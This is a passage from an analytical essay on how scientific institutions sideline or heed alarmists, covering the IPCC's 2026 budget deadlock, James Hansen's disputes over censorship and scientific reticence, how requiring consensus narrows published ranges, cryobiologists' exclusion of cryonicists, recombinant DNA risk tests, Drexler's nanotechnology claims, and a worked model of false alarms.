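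The panel has also had a financial crisis in 2026. The deadlock behind it began before the Americans left, though their departure may have made the shortage of money worse. Governments have been arguing since 2024 about when to publish the next three main reports. Many want all three in time for the "global stocktake" of 2028, the review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions after the stocktake. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting, which was the sixth in a row to end without a schedule. Governments also failed to agree on a budget there.

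A respectable argument for the slower schedule is that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, so finishing by 2028 would leave them less than three years. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, describes supporters of this schedule as wanting a reasonable pace that does not "politicise" the science by tying it to the stocktake. Two of the four options considered in Addis Ababa would have delivered every report by October 2028, while the slowest would have run to July 2029. But Daniela Schmidt, a former lead author, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget* that delay would only "buy time for those who do not want to implement change." Hecht and Tirpak had used almost the same words about the American agencies of 1986.

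The disagreement over the schedule then delayed the budget, because some governments objected to proposals that seemed to favor one timetable over another. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and IPCC author, explained in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks that without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has on its own running costs or on author meetings. The Advisory Group had been poor because no government was responsible for it, but the IPCC nearly had to stop much of its work because all the governments were responsible for it and could not agree.

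Governments met again online in the first week of December and approved a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise." A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part, after more than 30 had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections. In its announcement, the panel said its work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would go on only under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

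The delegates put off deciding the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted later reports have largely got what they wanted without winning a vote.

In 1997 Agrawala suggested that a large majority should be enough to approve the summaries, so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest. Schmidt made a similar suggestion in October 2026, that the panel could declare that most members agree and name those who are blocking. Either change would keep governments in the panel while limiting what any one of them could block. But Agrawala doubted that governments would give up powers they had grown used to, and under the present rules all of them would have to agree to the change.

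## The view that consensus procedures filter out alarming estimates: James Hansen and climate assessment

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but scientists write the underlying reports, and some critics think the scientists' own habits make those reports too mild. On this view, a professional body can reduce the influence of its most alarmed members without expelling them. They still help write the chapters, but a statement needs broad agreement before it goes into the report, so the highest estimates tend to drop out.

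James Hansen's career supports this view best. A climate modeler, he directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies until 2013 and complained for decades that his profession understated the danger. But government officials also interfered with what he told Congress and the press, and their censorship is easy to confuse with his colleagues' disagreement.

### What Hansen told the Senate

Hansen was giving warnings before the IPCC existed. In *Testimony by James Hansen*, his 2007 statement to a House committee, he recalls first testifying to Congress in early 1982, at a hearing Al Gore organized.

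Hansen's most famous appearance was before the Senate energy committee on June 23, 1988. He told the senators that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence," and that the effect was already changing the odds of summer heat waves (Hansen 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*).

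Hansen also used the figure of 99 percent, but only for his confidence that the warming trend was real. The world had warmed by about 0.4°C relative to the average for 1950 to 1980, and he put the probability of a chance warming of that size at about 1 percent. This estimate depended on knowing how much the climate varies by itself, and the temperature record covered only about a century. To identify the cause, he separately compared the observations with his models, which predicted warming of about the same size, along with details such as a cooling stratosphere and more warming in winter than in summer. He conceded that in these details the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge," and that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

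The magazine Time quoted a blunter remark: "It is time to stop waffling so much."

### The White House edits and the colleagues' objections

In the spring of 1989, officials and fellow scientists both challenged Hansen within a month. *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger* (Hansen, 2024), a draft chapter of a memoir, describes how the White House Office of Management and Budget demanded three changes on Friday, May 5, to testimony he was due to give Gore's Senate subcommittee on Monday.

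The office added a paragraph describing Hansen's results as estimates "from evolving computer models and not as reliable predictions." It also wrote that nobody knew how much natural processes and human activities each contributed to the factors driving climate change. Hansen had written that many policies would slow the growth of carbon dioxide and make economic sense regardless of the greenhouse effect. The office turned this into a rule that any such policy should make sense regardless of the greenhouse effect.

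Earlier in the 1980s, NASA had let Hansen testify as a private citizen when he objected to White House edits. This time it told him to accept the changes or not testify. He accepted them, then faxed Gore to suggest that the senator question him about them. The New York Times ran the story on its front page on Monday morning. Gore told reporters that the edits served an "ideologically based do-nothing approach," the Los Angeles Times reported. *May 8, 1989* (2026), a post on the climate history site All Our Yesterdays, quotes a source saying that the budget office confirmed altering the testimony.

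This was political censorship whether or not the edits were scientifically sound, which was also disputed. Hansen acknowledged in 2007 that some other scientists agreed with the edits, and answered that "it was supposed to be my testimony." The Christian Science Monitor's *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games*, an editorial from that May, condemned the budget office but also said Hansen was claiming more certainty for computer projections than the science warranted. Both criticisms can be right, since a climate modeler could have endorsed the added caveat about models and still objected to officials inserting it into Hansen's testimony.

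On June 2, 1989, Science published "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat," Richard Kerr's report on a scientific meeting in Amherst, Massachusetts. A post on the history site All Our Yesterdays, *June 2, 1989* (2022), calls it a good article with a bad title. Hansen quotes two passages from Kerr's report in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). One participant said that in a secret ballot most people at the meeting would say the greenhouse warming was "probably there." Another was bothered by "a scientist telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves."

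Hansen takes these remarks as evidence that his colleagues agreed with him but were reluctant to speak. The second remark supports him. The first is more ambiguous, because "probably there" is weaker than "a high degree of confidence." A scientist who thought the warming was probable but not established would have been accurate in declining to tell Congress that it was established.

### NASA's press office

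Hansen's next conflict was also with officials. In December 2005 he gave a talk at a large scientific meeting, and about a week later his institute released figures showing record global warmth for the year. By his account, press officials at NASA headquarters then required him to get approval for every interview and web posting and to hand over his calendar of talks. They threatened "dire consequences" if he disobeyed, and they refused to let him speak to National Public Radio. He took the story to the New York Times, which published it on January 29, 2006. References collected by the Union of Concerned Scientists show that NASA's administrator issued a statement on scientific openness within a week and that a young political appointee soon resigned.

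Fourteen senators asked for an investigation. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) found that from the fall of 2004 to early 2006 the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in news releases and media access. The press office had refused the radio interview partly because it was concerned that Hansen would discuss policy. The investigators found no credible evidence that senior officials had ordered this, though Hansen believed the problem started at the top. Their finding is weakened by the fact that they asked to interview more people from the White House science office and never got an answer.

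The investigators also found that nobody had interfered with the research itself. NASA scientists kept publishing in journals and speaking at conferences, and none of 287 authors surveyed at four NASA centers reported suppression of their research. So the press office can help explain why the public heard less about climate change in those years, but not why an IPCC report would be cautious, because IPCC authors read journals and could find everything Hansen published.

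### Scientific reticence

In his 2007 paper, Hansen offers an explanation that does apply to the IPCC. In a lawsuit by carmakers against California's air regulator, a lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that seas would probably rise more than a meter this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't, although he says glaciologists had sounded deeply worried in conversation and email. He called their silence "scientific reticence."

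Hansen traced part of scientists' reticence about alarming estimates to what he called the John Mercer effect. In 1978 Mercer warned that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise seas by several meters. The scientists who called the paper alarmist seemed to Hansen more authoritative than Mercer, and he believed they did better at winning grants. He had a similar experience. After he and his colleagues published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund their research and criticized the paper at a workshop. He also thought journals more readily accepted papers "larded with caveats," and that scientists worried more about raising a false alarm than about a disaster decades away.

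Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove any of this. Scientists' private worries are hard to check, and a glaciologist might say nothing in public because the evidence is thin. A news article on the paper, carried by BioEd Online, credited him with flawless credentials but said his impatience with caution had dismayed other scientists.

The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century, but left out rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets. Hansen gave an example in which the ice sheets add 1 centimeter between 2005 and 2015, and the amount doubles every decade. The total after nine decades is 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 256 = 511 centimeters, or about 5 meters. About half of that comes in the last decade, and by 2025 the ice sheets would have added only 3 centimeters. People could therefore watch such a process for 20 years without seeing anything dramatic.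 The total is also extremely sensitive to the doubling time, for which Hansen had little direct evidence. He said he couldn't prove it was ten years, but was confident that his curve was better than a straight line.

Glaciologists, including Tad Pfeffer, were already working on upper limits. A reply associated with Pfeffer was discussed on RealClimate (2008), a blog run by climate scientists. Its criticism was that the 5-meter figure was hypothetical and that an untested hypothesis should not be presented as a supported theory.

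The evidence since then favors the skeptics on the doubling time. In *Global Warming Acceleration and Recovery*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) wrote that the rate of ice melt had not increased in the past decade, whereas in Hansen's example it would have doubled. This doesn't refute him, because they were discussing fresh water entering the North Atlantic and his greatest worry in 2007 was West Antarctica. They also expect faster warming to speed up the melting. But for the first ten years or so, the IPCC authors' decision not to guess held up better than Hansen's guess.

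### Erring on the side of least drama

Fear of being wrong should make scientists wary of low estimates as well as high ones. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues used this point to improve on Hansen's explanation in *Climate change prediction* (2013). (One of them, Michael Oppenheimer, had helped plan the 1987 workshops that proposed limits on warming.) They hypothesized that scientists err "on the side of least drama" because they value objectivity, restraint and freedom from emotion. An alarming result provokes emotion, which feels unscientific, so scientists ask for more evidence before accepting it than they would for a reassuring one. A scientist who ignores this expectation risks losing colleagues' respect.

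Criticism from outside also discourages alarming estimates. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone, but the late winter was warmer than they expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused them of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised no more press releases until there was "a complete story to tell."

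Brysse and colleagues argue that politics can't be the only cause, because geologists in the 1980s also resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, and no industry had a stake in that. Their most direct evidence comes from an interview with Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole. He suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those the IPCC had published. If he was right, scientists filtered their own estimates, but he was only one ozone researcher talking about other people's reports.

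To test the hypothesis, Brysse and colleagues gathered earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations or expert reviews.

| Projection | Later finding | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 report: temperature and sea level | Both rose less than projected | Too high |
| 2001 report: sea level to rise by less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| 2001 report: temperature | 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | Within range |
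| 2007 report: models of Arctic summer sea ice | Ice shrank much faster than in the models | Too low |
| 2007 report: stronger hurricanes | A 2010 expert review broadly agreed | None clear |

The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but thin. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they have few cases and that the first report erred in the alarming direction. Projections of temperature, the quantity people argue about most, were about right in the three later reports taken together. Several of the comparisons also share much of their data, so they aren't independent confirmations. One item Brysse and colleagues list, the rapid growth of carbon dioxide emissions before the financial crisis, reflects how economies behaved more than how climate scientists treat alarming evidence.

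A contributor to RealClimate (2019) was unconvinced and suggested that the examples instead show "biases towards quantitative over qualitative reasoning," meaning that scientists leave out whatever they can't calculate, whether or not it is alarming. To test this, one could check whether assessments also leave out poorly understood processes that would make climate change milder. Omitting these just as readily would point to a bias toward numbers, while including them and omitting the alarming ones would support Brysse and colleagues, whose paper doesn't make this comparison.

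The IPCC's treatment of ice sheets in 2007 fits either account. The IPCC authors knew that parts of West Antarctica were changing much faster than their models predicted. They could have used the models anyway with a warning, offered several rough estimates, or labeled their figures a probable minimum. Instead they assumed that ice flow would stay roughly constant. Several of them later told Brysse's group that this was the best judgment possible at the time. Soon afterward, individual scientists estimated sea level rise as high as 2 meters.

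### How agreement shortens a range

A panel can also produce a mild report even if no one on it dislikes drama. Suppose five authors each estimate how far the sea will rise by 2100. Their ranges, in centimeters, are 10 to 60, 20 to 70, 30 to 90, 35 to 120, and 40 to 200. The range they publish depends on how many of them must consider a value plausible for it to be included.

| Authors who must accept a value | Published range (cm) |
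|---|---|
| At least one | 10 to 200 |
| At least three | 30 to 90 |
| All five | 40 to 60 |

Requiring all five to agree cuts 30 centimeters from the bottom of the widest range and 140 from the top, which lowers the midpoint from 105 to 50. The rule applies equally to high and low values, but the authors disagree much more about the worst case than about the best one, so most of the cut comes from the top. A city that built its sea wall for the top of the published range would plan for 60 centimeters, though four of the five authors think the sea could rise further. The report omits the most alarmed author's high estimates even though that author signed it and may have written the first draft.

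The IPCC doesn't require unanimity on every number, and its authors can describe a disagreement instead of settling it. In 2007 they stated that their range for sea level rise left out rapid changes in ice flow. Hansen complained that journalists reported the numbers as good news anyway.

### Has warming accelerated?

Hansen's most recent dispute with other climate scientists is about the pace of warming. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), he and his colleagues report that the global temperature jumped by more than 0.4°C in two years. They attribute about half of the jump to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and most of the rest to the International Maritime Organization's 2020 limits on ship pollution. Ship exhaust contains aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so cleaner fuel removed some cooling. The paper's subtitle is "Are the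 United Nations and the Public Well-Informed?"

Some scientists had rejected the idea of a sharp drop in aerosol cooling before the paper appeared. In a 2023 post, reproduced in a reader's comment on RealClimate (2025), the climate scientist Michael Mann argued that the IPCC represents the consensus and individual articles don't. Until a major assessment supported it, he wrote, a sharp decline was an "extraordinary claim lacking evidence." Waiting for an assessment is a reasonable defense against bad papers, but it is slow. The IPCC had last assessed the physical science in 2021, too early to say much about a rule from 2020, and its next reports may not appear before 2028 or 2029. Other replies were milder. In Climate Uncensored's *Has Global Warming Accelerated*, a researcher told a journalist who asked about Hansen's paper that scientists often draw slightly different conclusions from robust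 data because they start from different assumptions.

Measurements now support Hansen's claim that warming has accelerated. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026), an update of the figures in the last IPCC report, puts human-caused warming at about 0.27°C per decade and attributes the pace to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker aerosol cooling. A 2009 assessment cited by Brysse and colleagues found about 0.19°C per decade over the previous 25 years. Hansen's own figure is 0.31°C, according to Briefly's *Oops, We Did It Again*, a news summary. The difference between his figure and the update's is about half the increase since the 2009 assessment. The update doesn't settle how much of the temperature jump in 2023 and 2024 came from the drop in ships' aerosol pollution.

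Temperatures rose much higher in late 2026. Baddour (2026), in *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week*, also reported the warmest August and October on record. November averaged 2.05°C above the 1850–1900 level. Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, calculated that this beat the previous record for any month by 0.27°C, the largest such jump in a dataset that begins in 1940. He attributed it to a record El Niño on top of accelerating warming. According to AP's *'Crazy' November record heat was so far above normal* (2026), many climate models had not projected such warmth for another seven or eight years.

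One month during a record El Niño is poor evidence about a long-term rate, because averages of many model runs smooth out such peaks. But Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Super-Duper El Nino and the Bigger Problem*, argue that human-caused warming probably strengthened this El Niño. If so, subtracting El Niño from the record would also remove some of the human effect. They also call the 2023–24 El Niño "moderate," whereas the 2025 paper called it weak. This matters because a stronger El Niño would explain more of that earlier jump and leave less to attribute to ships. Temperatures after the present El Niño fades will be a better test of how far the underlying rate has risen.

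### Caution and trust

The usual defense of cautious assessment is that governments will act on a report only if they trust it. Hansen largely accepts this. In his 2007 paper, he calls the IPCC's care an asset that makes its conclusions authoritative, and says reticence is "fine for the IPCC." The ozone episode of 1992 shows how a false alarm can backfire. A Wall Street Journal reporter thought it might have helped the people in the White House who wanted to do little about ozone. NASA had said only that a hole could form, so careful wording would not have been enough protection. Brysse and colleagues, however, ask what credibility is for if scientists never use it to warn anyone.

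Hansen wanted a second body to give the warning, so he asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the ice sheets and report in plain language what was known about the threat. A separate panel could discuss a 2-meter rise without risking the IPCC's reputation, though governments that had negotiated every line of an IPCC summary might give the panel less attention. The IPCC could also print the highest estimates beside the agreed range, with the reasons most authors rejected them, so that readers could see how much the need for agreement had narrowed the range.

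Hansen was never sidelined in the sense used for Ruiz and her cable board. The Department of Energy cost him a grant, but years before the IPCC existed. After the 1989 hearing, an administration spokesman promised that nobody would retaliate against him, and he ran his institute for another 24 years. *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, Wigley and Barnett's chapter in the IPCC's first report, lists him as a contributor. He was more like a board member who keeps her seat but loses the vote. On the cause of the warming, he lost only for a time. By Brysse and colleagues' account, the IPCC definitively attributed it to human activity in 1995, seven years after he had told the Senate much the same thing.

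## The view that the alarmists were wrong or lost trust by their own conduct

Hansen was right about the cause of global warming, and he kept his laboratory while he argued about it. Some others who raise alarms turn out to be wrong, or they alienate the scientists whose help they need, and a new institution may then have good reason to do without them. Error and bad conduct are separate charges, since an engineer can be right about a leaking tank and still insult everyone who could have fixed it. Bad conduct may justify keeping someone off a committee, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. An error reflects on a person's judgment, though how much depends on what they claimed and how sure they said they were.

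### Publicity before research

Luke Muehlhauser studied the early growth of several fields to inform Open Philanthropy's funding of research on risks from advanced AI. He chose cases mainly because they resembled that research as it stood in mid-2016 and had good histories written about them (Muehlhauser 2017, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*). He read or skimmed more than 50 books, studying bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields much more quickly.

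Two of the quick studies covered cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, two fields that had grown unusually slowly. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Muehlhauser found that advocates in both fields wrote for a broad popular audience before they had done much technical work. Their media coverage irritated cryobiologists (who study the effects of cold on living things) and chemists, who thought an unsupported idea was getting more attention than their research. Some of these scientists also suspected, wrongly, that the attention had brought the advocates a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by dismissing the sciences from which they most needed recruits and grants. Muehlhauser suggests that cryobiologists and chemists did "boundary work" to keep the advocates out largely as a result.

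Muehlhauser stresses that he is very uncertain whether any of this slowed the two fields much. Perhaps they grew slowly only because their basic claims were doubtful. Two cases can't settle the question, since in both the advocates had an irritating manner and also promised something nobody could demonstrate. He also worked quickly and made mistakes, such as dating the National Nanotechnology Initiative to 2003 instead of 2000.

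Another of his cases shows that publicity before research need not ruin a cause. In 1964 Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, an exposé of factory farming. Public outrage led to a British commission, headed by the zoology professor Roger Brambell, that recommended regulations to protect farm animals. But Harrison was attacking farming practices, so zoologists had no reason to take her book as an insult to their field. This suggests that disparaging the neighboring science does more harm than seeking publicity.

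Drexler only partly fits the pattern. He published a technical paper five years before his popular book, and *Nanosystems* came out eight years before the Initiative began. His opponents could be rude too. Mark Modzelewski, the president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, mocked "Drexlerians" and "pseudo-pundits." He resigned in May 2004. *Nano News, Robot Nurses, Racing Sperm, etc*, in The New Atlantis, cites several sources who said his remarks had irked the companies he represented and led to his ouster. The Alliance hired a replacement and carried on. Drexler's side couldn't replace him, because the public identified molecular manufacturing with him and any damage to his reputation also hurt the idea.

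### How cryobiologists excluded cryonicists

Cryonicists promised a benefit rather than warning of a technology's dangers, so they were not early alarmists. Their case is relevant only to whether a profession shuts people out because of how they behave.

Most of the story comes from Mike Darwin, a cryonicist at Alcor, which freezes and stores the dead. In *Cold War*, Darwin (1991) calls himself one of the "generals" in the conflict and warns readers that he is prejudiced. He quotes letters and minutes but also relies on private conversations and unnamed informants.

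Darwin writes that cryobiologists and cryonicists started on fairly good terms. Around 1963 Robert Ettinger sent the manuscript of *The Prospect of Immortality*, the book that launched cryonics, to cryobiologists, who were divided over it. In July 1968 a New York cryonics society unexpectedly had to freeze its first patient and phoned Arthur Rowe, a cryobiologist, who gave practical advice. Several cryobiologists accepted research money from cryonicists or sat on their scientific advisory board. By about 1970, colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the board to resign. Rowe became a stern critic of cryonics and often compared reviving a frozen person to turning hamburger back into a cow.

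Darwin reports, citing an unnamed manager at the company, that Harold Meryman, as president of the Society for Cryobiology, threatened a manufacturer of storage vessels with a boycott unless it stopped supplying cryonicists. In 1980 another cryobiologist, Maxim Persidsky, asked California's funeral board to investigate cryonics organizations and halt their work. In July 1982 Meryman tried to get new bylaws adopted at a meeting without a quorum. Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist and Society member, objected, so the Society sent ballots to all its members, who approved the bylaws by a large majority. The bylaws took effect that September.

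Other documents confirm the exclusion, but the boycott is much less certain. The Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) still let two-thirds of the governors refuse or expel anyone who practiced or promoted "freezing deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation." ciphergoth's blog post *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010) reproduces the policy statement that accompanied the rule. In it, the Society said that people could do as they liked with their remains, but that "cadaver freezing is not science." The cryonicists conceded in their own magazine, *Cryonics* (1983), that the vote had gone heavily against them.

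In 1985 the governors also voted, ten in favor and one abstaining, not to publish two abstracts that cryonicists had presented at the annual meeting. The cryonicists had cooled dogs and replaced their blood, research that Darwin says was unrelated to cryonics. James Southard, the Society's vice president, suggested on television in 1989 that the work had failed peer review. But according to the minutes Darwin quotes, the governors' reason was that publication "would be detrimental to the Society."

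### Did bad conduct come first?

If cryonicists were excluded for disparaging cryobiologists, the disparagement should have come first, but Darwin puts the exclusion first. He describes cryonicists' criticism as very mild until the mid-1970s and says they turned aggressive in the mid-1980s, a few years after the ban. This is weak evidence, because a cryonicist would naturally remember his own side as polite. But Muehlhauser recommends Darwin's article above any other history of the dispute and doesn't explain why he reads the sequence differently.

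Darwin also tells a story that partly supports the view that cryonicists lost trust through their own conduct. At the Society's 1981 meeting in St. Louis, a session chair invited him to show slides of a cryonics operation, and about 15 people watched. A sympathetic cryobiologist later told him that wild rumors had spread about pictures of severed heads and that the officers were asking what would happen if the press found out. If the cryobiologist was right, the officers feared embarrassment more than they resented any insult.

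Peter Mazur, one of the Society's directors, gave his reasons in a 1986 letter to its lawyer. He thought the cryonicists' approach had no scientific validity, worried about media attention, and objected that they charged their clients. Only the worry about the media matches Muehlhauser's findings. The complaint about fees is more serious than an accusation of seeking publicity, because cryonicists were selling dying people a service that nobody could show would work. A scientific society may reasonably refuse to be associated with such sales, but it is less clear how they justified suppressing two abstracts about dogs.

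Ettinger and Saul Kent, another early cryonicist, believed that cryobiologists would have supported them, or at least kept quiet, if cryonics had grown large enough to pay for mainstream research. Cryobiologists did take grants in the 1960s, which is some evidence for this. The same behavior might have drawn less opposition if the field had been richer.

### Testing the fears about recombinant DNA

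Recombinant DNA is the clearest example of experts testing a warning and finding it wrong. Pollack had feared that gut bacteria carrying DNA from SV40, the monkey tumor virus, might give people cancer. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) reports that Pollack and his colleague Joseph Sambrook drafted a letter about such dangers to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it.

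The worry had a factual basis. SV40 had contaminated some lots of polio vaccine, and Fredrickson reports that a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to the virus in many vaccinated people. SV40 could evidently get into people, but nobody knew whether bacteria carrying its DNA could infect anyone.

In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. Microbiologists had taken it from a hospital patient in the 1920s and grown it ever since. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that the specialists agreed K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a germ that causes disease.

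This made an epidemic from K-12 very unlikely, but it didn't fully answer Pollack, because harmless bacteria might still carry a tumor virus's DNA into the gut and release it there. NIH scientists Wallace Rowe (not the cryobiologist) and Malcolm Martin led experiments to test that possibility. They chose polyoma, which causes tumors in mice and infects them easily, so if the method could spread a virus at all, the mice should become infected. They joined polyoma DNA to two kinds of carrier, plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and grew the product in weakened K-12. They then gave the material to mice by mouth and by injection and checked for signs of polyoma infection.

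Mice that received living bacteria with polyoma virus DNA on a plasmid didn't become infected. In 1979, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, reported results for phages carrying either one copy of the virus's DNA or two copies joined end to end. Polyoma DNA forms a ring, which researchers have to cut open to insert into a phage. A single copy stays cut, but two joined copies contain one unbroken sequence, which can sometimes break free and close into a working ring. Phages and phage DNA with single copies never infected mice or cultured mouse cells. The double copies, when injected, were at least ten million times less infectious than the virus itself, and none of the material infected mice that swallowed it.

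Rowe and Martin had picked a hard test, because the double copies gave the virus its best chance of escape. The result is strong evidence that a tumor virus is far less dangerous in weakened K-12 than in its natural form. The researchers could already handle the natural virus, so a laboratory that cloned its DNA this way was reducing the hazard.

Susan Wright, whose book *Molecular Politics* covers the making of these rules, objects to how scientists chose the test. Grist quotes the transcript of a planning meeting she studied, in which one participant admitted that using known disease germs would make more scientific sense but would go "politically in the wrong direction." Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology." Grist also says some test animals did get tumors.

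These quotations show that some of the planners wanted reassuring results, so the experiments shouldn't count as evidence about every bacterium someone might use. A dangerous strain with a plasmid that spreads easily between bacteria could behave quite differently. But the planners' motives don't change what happened to the mice, and most laboratories were using the K-12 strain.

### How the NIH relaxed the rules

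The NIH committee started drafting changes to its guidelines in the spring of 1977, before the Falmouth meeting. In July 1978 the NIH mailed its proposal to more than 2,500 people, and 170 replied. The revised guidelines of December 1978 lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. From then on the NIH changed the rules about every three months, exempting more kinds of work and requiring less approval in advance. Most experiments with K-12 eventually became exempt, according to NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions under Section III-F-6*.

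The largest change therefore came before Chan and colleagues published, and before the NIH issued its first formal risk-assessment plan in 1979. In late 1978 officials were relying mainly on expert judgment about K-12, which the mouse experiments later supported, rather than on published attempts to cause an infection.

Nonscientists didn't necessarily exaggerate the danger. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. The members started out knowing nothing about recombinant DNA, heard more than 75 hours of testimony, and in January 1977 recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The NIH might have kept such people off its own committee for efficiency, but the Cambridge board gives little reason to think they would have panicked.

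### Drexler and the self-replicating machine

Drexler changed his own warning. In June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in the journal Nanotechnology that molecular manufacturing would work better and be easier to achieve without self-replicating machines that could run wild. They said a factory could make products, including parts for more factories, while being "no more mobile than a desktop printer." They wanted people to worry instead about weapons, economic disruption and political abuse.

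Smalley had said that self-replicating nanomachines were impossible. Phoenix and Drexler said only that they were unnecessary. A company has no reason to build a dangerous machine if a safe one is cheaper, but someone could still build the dangerous kind on purpose.

The change still partly supports Drexler's critics. He had made runaway replication famous in 1986, and schoolchildren were writing frightened essays about it 17 years later. The New Atlantis notes that he had spent about a decade saying that gray goo was extremely unlikely. If so, he had let his most alarming claim circulate for years without correcting it as forcefully as he had first made it. A committee that wanted reliable advice about risks could fairly hold this against him, but not treat his retreat as proof that molecular manufacturing was impossible or harmless, because he had not withdrawn his technical proposal or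 his other warnings.

### What a false alarm proves

Talbot reports that by 1983, researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant molecules, and nobody had demonstrated any hazard. This might suggest that the people who gave the warning were wrong.

But much of that work took place under rules that the warning had produced, so the years without an accident don't show how dangerous the work would have been without those rules. By late 1979 Berg doubted that his group would have raised the issue in the same way if it had known that everyone would settle on K-12 and on plasmids that don't spread. The group had imagined laboratories using many strains, some of which might survive in the gut. The polyoma experiments are better evidence than the lack of accidents, because Rowe and Martin were trying to cause the infection that people feared.

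The absence of gray goo tells us even less. Nobody has built Drexler's assemblers, so nobody has observed how they behave.

A warning can also be reasonable when the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose Ruiz, the metallurgist with the bridge cables, warns about 20 unrelated defects over her career, each with a 1-in-20 chance of causing a collapse. A collapse costs 100 units, and an inspection that would prevent it costs 1. Heeding all 20 warnings costs 20 units, while ignoring them all costs 100 on average, even though about 19 of the defects would never have brought down a bridge. If the inspections worked, there would be no collapses, and anyone who judged Ruiz by counting collapses would call her an alarmist.

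If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as preventing it, a warning is worth heeding whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100. An honest forecaster who issued warnings near that threshold would look wrong about 99 times out of 100.

A record of false alarms should still count against the person who raised them. Suppose the board starts out thinking it equally likely that each of Ruiz's warnings has a 1-in-20 chance of being right, or that she is a crank and the chance is 1 in 1,000. Inspectors can tell afterward whether each danger was real, so each false alarm should make the board think it more likely that she is a crank.

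| False alarms in a row | Chance that Ruiz's judgment is good | Average cost of ignoring her next warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 38% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 27% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 18% | 0.99 |

The inspection costs 1, so the board should keep listening until it has seen about 30 false alarms in a row. Most people would give up much sooner. The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the board thought at the start that Ruiz was almost certainly a crank, it would stop earlier or never inspect.

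This argument is easy to abuse. Anyone can make a remote danger seem worth a precaution by imagining a large enough loss, and precautions have drawbacks of their own, such as delaying research on medicines. The argument also applies only to people who present a possible danger as a possibility. Someone who told the public that a disaster was certain can't later claim to have meant 1 chance in 20. Pollack does well by this standard, because he had said it would be a disaster if one of the viruses in use turned out to cause human cancer, without claiming that any of them did.

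### Exclusion before the test

The main reply to the charge of error is that the decisions to sideline the alarmists came first, so later findings can't have caused them. Before the February 1975 conference, Asilomar's organizers decided not to invite Signer. That was more than two years before Falmouth and four years before the polyoma results. The NIH's advisory committee began as 14 scientists and, as Talbot reports, got its first two lay members in 1976, also before the tests. Congress dropped the study of molecular manufacturing in November 2003. Drexler published his retreat seven months later, and the National Research Council didn't call his ideas unproven until 2006. The cryobiologists passed their rule when no one had tried to revive a frozen person.

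The recombinant DNA case poses another problem for this view, because the people whose fears failed the test were mostly the ones in charge. Berg had helped turn Pollack's worry into an official concern, and he remained one of the most influential people in the debate after he changed his mind. Signer and the members of Science for the People had asked about eugenics, weapons and who controls research, which no experiment on mice could answer, so it is hard to explain their exclusion by saying they were proved wrong.

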